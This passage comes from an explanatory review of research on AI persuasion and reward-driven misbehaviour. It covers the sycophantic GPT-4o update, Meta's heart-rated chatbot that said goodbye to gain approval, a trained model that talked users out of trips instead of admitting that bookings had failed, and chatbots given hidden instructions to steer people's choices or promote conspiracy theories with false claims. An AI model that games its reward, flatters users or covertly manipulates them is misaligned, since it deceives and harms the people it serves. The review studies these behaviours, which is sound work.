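A developer can subtract a penalty from the score of misleading texts, which has the same effect as adding a reward for honest ones. In the soap example, a penalty of 1β lowers the share of invented deadlines after training from 29% to 13%. A penalty of 3β cancels their advantage and returns their share to the original 2%, and a penalty of 5β cuts it to about 0.3%.

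Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that prevents a rise in the general case, where the scores vary within each group. In the notation used here, it is

penalty = β × ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the original model's misleading texts and m₀ is the same average over its honest ones. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. They prove that this correction changes the trained model less than any other that prevents the rise, so it should sacrifice as little as possible of what the training was for. They have not yet tested that benefit in practice.

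All of this assumes that the developer can recognize a misleading text. Suppose 1% of the soap advertisements invent a deadline and another 1% use a real deadline that the soap maker set only to hurry people. Both have an advantage of 3β, but an automatic checker can recognize only the first kind. A larger penalty could make up for the checker's misses if they were random, but the checker never recognizes the second kind. Even an unlimited penalty on invented deadlines would therefore let the second kind grow to 17% of the texts.

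In the booking setting, Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained no longer claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter reduced harmful behaviour in some other settings, but none of the versions they tried worked reliably.

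They also tried adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the problem was getting smaller.

### Chatbots trained on real users' approval

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a language model for users of Meta's chatbot. Users can mark a message with a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined its reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

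Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted rate of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change Meta measured in live split tests. Predictions this good greatly reduce the need for live tests, because a developer can reject weak versions without showing them to anyone. This reward model only had to rank whole chatbots by their average score, which is easier than ranking two similar texts, as AdLlama's reward model had to do.

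In a live split test, a small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% over the version without it, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. The larger gain was from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, or about one extra heart for every 3,600 messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the kind of personal attention that Barnes had expected an AI companion to supply on a large scale. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one.

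The chatbot said "bye" more often as the weight on the new reward increased. The word appeared in 0.72% of its responses without the reward, 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the large one. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart. The goodbyes probably didn't cause the hearts, since people tend to leave one at the end of a conversation they have enjoyed. But the reward model could not distinguish correlation from cause, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye at every turn to people who were still talking. The rise to 2.8% is what the amplification formula would give for an advantage of about 1.4β.

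Repeated goodbyes are easy to notice and do little harm, but a warm, false answer is harder to spot. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they advise developers to use it only alongside separate checks, including one for factuality.

A more public failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

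OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In terms of the formula, flattery's penalty shrank and its advantage grew. The release changed many things at once, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so it is uncertain how much of the flattery came from that reward.

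Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users' thumbs-up ratings might be worse than the judgements of paid raters because the person rating an answer is usually the one who asked the question. A user who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it, while an independent rater is less likely to have the same misconception.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran a split test with a small number of users. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use, and the results were favourable. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' response. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

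The split test was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Both counted a thumbs-up from users as success, so a model that won approval through flattery would do well on both. AdLlama's test had the same weakness, since Meta trained the model on clicks and then counted clicks. A test is more likely to expose this kind of error if it measures something the training did not reward, such as whether buyers return the product or users later regret following the advice.

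After withdrawing the update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the split tests look good.

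## Controlled experiments on conversations with language models

Researchers can give a chatbot a goal hidden from its users, randomly assign people to talk to it or to something else, and then measure what those people choose, believe or give away, not just whether they like the chatbot. Most experiments of this kind date from 2025 and 2026. They found much larger effects from a conversation than the holdout experiments found from an advertisement, but part of that gap exists because the researchers paid people to sit through the conversation.

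### A shopping assistant that promoted certain books

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well an assistant sells when instructed to. Their 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books, each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored.

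This random choice gives the experiment a baseline. If promotion had no effect, about 20% of people would end up with a sponsored book, whatever their tastes.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five leading models. In one group, the model showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In another, it was told to persuade people to pick the sponsored ones. Two more groups also talked to a model told to persuade them, but one saw "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, while in the other the model was told to hide what it was doing.

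| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is a group average. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

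Active persuasion raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points compared with search, a relative increase of 173%. Chat without persuasion raised it by only 4.4 points, which could be chance. If persuasion never put anyone off a sponsored book, it changed the choice of about half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored one. Only 22% of the group with open persuasion and no label reported any bias, although those who did were usually right about which books the model had favoured.

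The models praised sponsored books lavishly, but praise was so common that it can't explain why some people chose a sponsored book and others didn't. The models rarely made things up. The tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. On average, the model wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. An assistant that describes every product in the shop is also writing the competitors' advertisements, which an advertiser seldom gets to do. Because the models picked these tactics during each conversation, the association doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

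After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models created genuine conviction, since people who had talked to a persuading model kept their books as often as anyone else. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book, so they probably cared little which book they got, which would also explain why they were easy to steer. The assistant also drew its suggestions from the five books that best matched each request, so the sponsored one was usually a sensible pick.

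The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, so roughly one in seven of the people who had kept it changed their minds. It fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat group and hardly at all in the search group. (The researchers later found they couldn't deliver the e-books and paid their price in cash instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.) The result is strong evidence that a model can steer a choice between similar cheap products, but weak evidence about whether it could sell someone a bad or expensive one.

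*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied bad choices, but only hypothetical ones. Its 233 participants read about a problem, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work, and rated one good option and three harmful ones before and after talking to a GPT-4o agent. One agent was designed to help. A second was secretly rewarded with points for steering people to a harmful option. A third had the same hidden incentive and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, including guilt trips and false urgency.

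In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the agent had only a hidden aim, 59.6% when it also had the list of tactics, and 28.3% when it was the helpful agent. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the hidden aim and 35.8% for the helpful agent.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Adding the tactics made no measurable difference, though with about 39 people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up. The tactics may have made the agent easier to spot, since 29% of the people who met that agent in the financial problems mentioned signs of influence without being asked, compared with 13% for the agent with only a hidden aim.

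### Telling people what the chatbot is for

The labels and warning in the bookshop lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, from 61.2% to 55.5%. Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish this drop from zero, but a drop of about 12 points is also within the margin of error, and even that would leave most of the effect in place. They recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes this comparison a little weaker than the others.

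A different kind of notice, which disclosed the chatbot's instructions, worked better in politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. With no notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points. At least 98% of every group knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order not to reveal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

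Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found less benefit from disclosing the aim alone. They told some participants beforehand that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference well within what chance could produce. Perhaps knowing that someone is trying to persuade you matters much less than knowing that they have orders to hide it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell from their experiment which of these had the effect.

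### Model size, training, prompts and personal information

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. They measured agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale and compared it with a control group's, which had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average. The table shows how much various changes added to this shift.

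| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | +3.5 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, open models | +2.3 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, commercial models | +0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | +0.4 |

The reward model is the closest thing in these experiments to an advertiser's testing programme, but it selects the best of several versions by predicting their effect instead of measuring it on an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of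 a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. The gain was smaller for commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike, which also limits the gain from testing headlines.

The researchers also trained open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this did not make the models detectably more persuasive.

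Personal information added less than one point however the researchers used it, even when they trained the models on each person's age, politics, opinions and reasons. This is a small effect compared with those claimed for advertisements matched to personality. But the researchers were comparing chatbots that had a profile of the user with chatbots that didn't, and both could read what the user typed. A good reply to someone's stated objection is already personal, so a profile may add little to it.

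*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes the wider evidence on personalization as mixed. In one set of short online debates, an AI that knew its opponents' demographic details changed their level of agreement more often than human debaters did. That result doesn't show how much the details helped, because the human debaters differed from the AI in many other ways.

### More claims and less accuracy

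Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive, ahead of storytelling. Two methods that campaigners regard well did worse than simply telling the model to persuade: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience.

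The strategies that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. However, the extra claims were less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. On those figures, it made about twice as many true claims and about four times as many false ones.

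The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it was no more persuasive than when given the ordinary instruction to use facts. This was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

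False claims can become more common even if they don't help persuade people, as long as nothing penalizes them. Selection by the reward model made the open models more persuasive and cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training could shift opinion by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The average combination in their experiments shifted opinion by 9.4 points, with 16% of its claims inaccurate.

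### Why the effects look so much larger than those of advertising

A shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale seems far larger than one extra purchase per 5,000 people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots directly with campaign advertising. Joshua Kalla also co-wrote the review of campaign experiments that estimated the average effect of campaigning on votes at zero. In the paper's main experiment, some people talked to a chatbot about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges, and others watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video on the subject.

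The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted 13.6% of people, while the estimated effect of a video, based on an earlier experiment, was 5.9%.

Chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as campaign advertising on one issue and a little over twice as persuasive on the other, but the conversation took several times as long as the video. In both cases, the researchers paid participants, who gave the video or chatbot their full attention and stated an opinion immediately afterwards. Most of the difference between these results and those of the holdout experiments must come from these shared conditions.

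### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence in older studies that models and people differ overall in persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with much more skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 typed conversations. The persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and each had about eight hours of paid research time. The table gives the change in opinion compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

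| Persuader | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said instead. Any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

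The debaters typed about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, the result doesn't show which mattered most. The platform also put the humans at a slight disadvantage, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

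Across all the groups, human and machine, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, so if the pattern held, adding another 4 points would require tripling the number again, to more than 110 claims in one conversation. Adding more claims has diminishing returns, as does testing more versions of a headline.

The donation test measured money instead of opinions. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The ratio of about three to one is uncertain, since the canvassers' true effect could lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The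 canvassers also had to type, although their experience was in talking to people in person.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation test, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. These results support Barnes's doubts about opinions measured right after a conversation.

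### Changing minds and getting people to act

Facts were less effective when the goal was to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions, which meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. In the two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation.

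The second experiment compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, working up from a small request to a larger one by 20.6, and combining all the strategies by 23.7. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, but the correlation between the two effects is imprecise because there were only eight strategies to compare.

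Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. Hopkins had similarly found that toothpaste advertising worked mainly on people who already brushed. A chatbot trained on changes in stated opinion might therefore be poor at selling, and training on sales might produce one that is poor at changing people's convictions.

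### Conspiracy theories and the instruction to be accurate

The experiments on political issues can't easily separate true conclusions from false ones, because most policies are matters of opinion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used conspiracy theories instead. Each of the 3,996 Americans in its four experiments named a theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The study's fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

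| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after promotion | Belief after debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, arguing against a conspiracy changed beliefs no more on average than arguing for one, although debunking was more likely to change a belief drastically. In the experiment without safeguards, people who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative, and its arguments as stronger, than people who heard the case against one did. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference.

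Adding one instruction, to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy by nearly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Some of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the conspiracy as told, often because the accurate facts it started to present were evidence against it. Belief in the conspiracy fell in those conversations. When the model did argue for the conspiracy, promotion kept 64% of the effect it had without the instruction.

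The remaining effect shows the limits of checking claims one at a time. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context, as Hopkins did with Schlitz's washed bottles. Researchers call this paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model raised belief in the conspiracy by 11.5 points. When instructed to be accurate, it still raised belief by about 5 points.

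The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy when told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that won't promote a conspiracy when told to.

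When a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims from the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. Outside an experiment, people who hear a persuasive falsehood rarely get a correction so soon.

### Whether a supply of claims is the new lever

The techniques that worked in conversations overlap only partly with the ones that advertisers found.

| Technique | Tests of advertising and websites | Conversations with models |
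|---|---|---|
| Specific facts | Large increases in sales, by Hopkins's account | About 2 points more change in opinion, but weak for getting action |
| Scarcity and deadlines | 1.5% to 2.9% more revenue per visitor | Hardly tested alone; a list of manipulative tactics added nothing clear |
| Social proof | 2.3% more revenue per visitor | Common in the bookshop, with no clear link to choices |
| Matching the message to the person | Up to 50% more purchases, in a doubtful comparison | Less than 1 point from a profile of the user |
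| Finding people who already agree | Much cheaper customers | Most of the effect on petitions |
| Playing down the alternatives | Not measured | The strongest link to choices in the bookshop |

Much of the difference probably reflects the outcome measured. A countdown can hurry someone who is about to book a hotel room, but people don't adopt a view on immigration because of a deadline. For opinions, a chatbot's main advantage over a copywriter is a huge store of claims and unlimited room to make them. A copywriter paid for every inch of advertising space and had to pick one appeal for all readers, so the advertisement failed if that appeal was wrong for most of them.

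The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the amount of information matters. In their study of believers in conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues removed one element of the conversation at a time. Without facts or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Asking for short replies halved the length and removed a third of the claims without detectably weakening the effect, and belief fell by 13.8 points. A single message that addressed the person's stated reasons had roughly four fifths of the effect of a full conversation. These results suggest that a few relevant facts account for most of the effect.

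This conflicts less with the debating experiments than it seems to. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, losing a third of them should reduce it by only about 1.5 points, which is just within the margin of error for the short replies. Another result is harder to reconcile. Chen and colleagues gave four models the instruction to use facts in their first experiment and found no overall benefit. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Evidently, a model asked for more facts won't always find ones that matter to the listener.

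Under the working definition, whether it is manipulative to persuade people with a large number of claims depends on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that the listener cares about, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, a listener who changes their mind is responding to reasons the chatbot gave. The third is a shortcut in people's judgement, and a chatbot that added claims to trigger it would be exploiting a weakness.

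Some of the evidence suggests that language models persuade people by giving them reasons. Removing the facts removed most of the effect on conspiracy beliefs, and in an earlier experiment the effect was larger among people who said they would revise their beliefs in response to evidence.

But the listeners were very poor at judging what they heard. In the debating experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. This is hardly surprising, since listeners heard 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes and had no time to look any of them up.

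A reason that the listener can't check still counts as a reason if the speaker is honest and competent, and most people learn medicine or history from such reasons. The many claims are therefore only as reliable as whoever chooses them. Liquozone's advertisements gave every reader the same invented Professor Pauli, whom readers couldn't check, while a language model can produce new plausible details for each listener.

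An experiment could separate the third explanation from the other two by adding true but irrelevant claims. If these persuaded people anyway, people would be responding to the number of claims rather than to the reasons they provide.

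## Persuasion by AI observed outside the laboratory

In most persuasion experiments, participants have agreed to discuss a set topic in exchange for money. In everyday use, people ask a chatbot for help with things like recipes and spreadsheets, so it has to find an opening to argue about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this difference matters by giving an everyday assistant a hidden political goal.

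### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

The researchers built a chatbot with web search, file uploads and a phone app, so that people could use it like ChatGPT. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a secret instruction about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The other 1,738 used the same assistant without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of those 1,738 to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, and everyone else to chat about something unrelated. About 81% of each group answered that survey.

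The secret instruction was to argue against whatever view of basic income the person had held at the start. The assistant was to wait until a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and then add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came, it was to say nothing about basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it. Participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

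Even so, the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant raised the subject in about two of them (3.4%). After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Most other political issues would have given the assistant even fewer chances. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

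| Outcome, in the direction argued | Covert mentions over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 17 to 25 |

Both models on the platform were persuasive. In a separate experiment, a single conversation shifted views on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and by 0.82 with the other.

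People who never heard the argument account for only part of the tenfold gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected nobody else, its effect on those who heard the argument was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of 0.36. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings were no more persuaded than the third with the fewest, although they heard the argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78.

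A passing remark is a weaker argument than a conversation on the subject. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. The timing of the surveys also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while many people had heard the covert argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. Taken at face value, these figures split the tenfold gap into a factor of two because the argument never reached some people, another two because its effect faded, and about two and a half because a brief remark is weaker. This split is rough, because people who discuss money just before a survey may differ from others, and Velez and colleagues warn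 against reading the comparison with that group as causal. They also dropped a planned follow-up survey, so the experiment can't show how long either effect lasted.

People in the covert group were more likely than those in the control group to say that the platform felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would lose customers by persuading them covertly. But the evidence for this loss is only what people said they would do. The covert group sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the platform as much.

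The experiment made persuasion easier than usual in some ways and harder in others. Ordinary users aren't paid to chat, and no company could choose such a convenient issue for every campaign. However, a determined company could train its model to persuade instead of relying on an instruction. It could also slant its full answers to users' questions, which might persuade them more than slipping two sentences into a conversation about something else.

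### The argument that attention is the bottleneck

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the setting of the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention and treat the chatbot as a trusted source, whereas a door-to-door canvasser has to win people's attention first. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue champion debaters, so Tadepalli reasons that the results should be visible by now if the skill carried over outside the laboratory. One example is OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying, and none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

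Simon (2026) also argues, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Campaign costs support this. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, considered both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. By Simon's account of their results, a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A conversation with a model costs very little, so most of that money is presumably spent on finding people willing to talk to it. Using AI would then cut the cost per persuaded voter by between a quarter and a half, which would help campaigns but not transform them.

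The same gap leads Linch (2026) to a low estimate of AI's persuasive ability in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention, and places current systems between the median person and the median professional. Linch gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, which is reasonable under this definition because a good salesperson must also be able to get meetings. But the lack of effects may also reflect how little access people have given these systems so far, which could change without any improvement in the models.

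### How many voters answered campaign chatbots

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms used chatbots to text with voters. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that one campaign got responses from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. The response rate was lower in an earlier race that year, for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. A group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

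A partner at one vendor gave a higher response rate, 5% to 10% of people, in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. The partner also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Both statements could be true if the firm texted the same people several times. All these figures come from campaigns and firms that want the method to look successful, so the true rates are unlikely to be much higher.

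Tadepalli adds that 10% to 20% of the people who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. The vendor gave NPR the same percentages for people who exchanged ten or more texts, which can take a few minutes, although it said some people had talked to its chatbot for hours. It is safer to assume the percentages refer to ten or more texts. Since only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, at most about one in 300 had anything like the conversations in the experiments.

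Most people drop out of political text conversations before AI plays much part. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone answers. One voter in Cleveland said she got up to five political texts a day and had no idea who was sending them. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Google's users had similarly learned to ignore advertisements after seeing too many poor ones. If chatbots make conversations cheaper, campaigns will probably send more texts, and voters may answer even fewer of them.

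How much a low reply rate matters also depends on what the campaign wants. The chatbots described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds. A campaign that wants to know what worries voters in its district could be satisfied with 10,000 answers, even if the reply rate is low.

### What the election results can show

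Tadepalli also cites the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who did about 90% of this spending, lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls because of a late swing toward them that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

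This inference is weak. Polls already include the effect of any advertisement that ran before the pollsters called, so only persuasion in the last days would show up as a polling error. Polls also go wrong because of who answers them and who turns out to vote, and those errors could easily hide a small swing the other way. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The holdout experiments also suggest that an advertisement would have a small effect whether a person or an AI wrote it.

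AI labels are another possible cause of weak results. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, in which researchers added AI disclaimers to both real and fake videos. Voters distrusted a video significantly more when it carried a disclaimer. Weak results from a labelled advertisement may therefore be poor evidence of how persuasive its content was.

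The chatbot's candidate won the Wisconsin race in a landslide, which could have happened whether the chatbot worked very well or did nothing. Even if it changed the votes of one in ten of the 10,000 people who replied, which would be a remarkable success, that would be only 1,000 votes, far too few to notice in such a lopsided race. Yet the same reasoning from election results would here support the opposite conclusion, that the chatbot was a triumph.

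Even if the campaign left a random group of voters untexted for comparison, it would struggle to measure the effect of the texts. An effect of 1,000 votes among 1.1 million people is about 0.1 percentage points, and detecting that reliably would take about four million voters in each group. A campaign could do much better by waiting until people reply and then randomly giving half of them a chatbot that only answers practical questions about voting. With 5,000 people in each half, and a survey that reached them all, it could detect a change of about three percentage points. The reply rates are good evidence that few people pay attention, but the election results are almost no evidence of what happens to those who do.

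### Assistants that already have their users' attention

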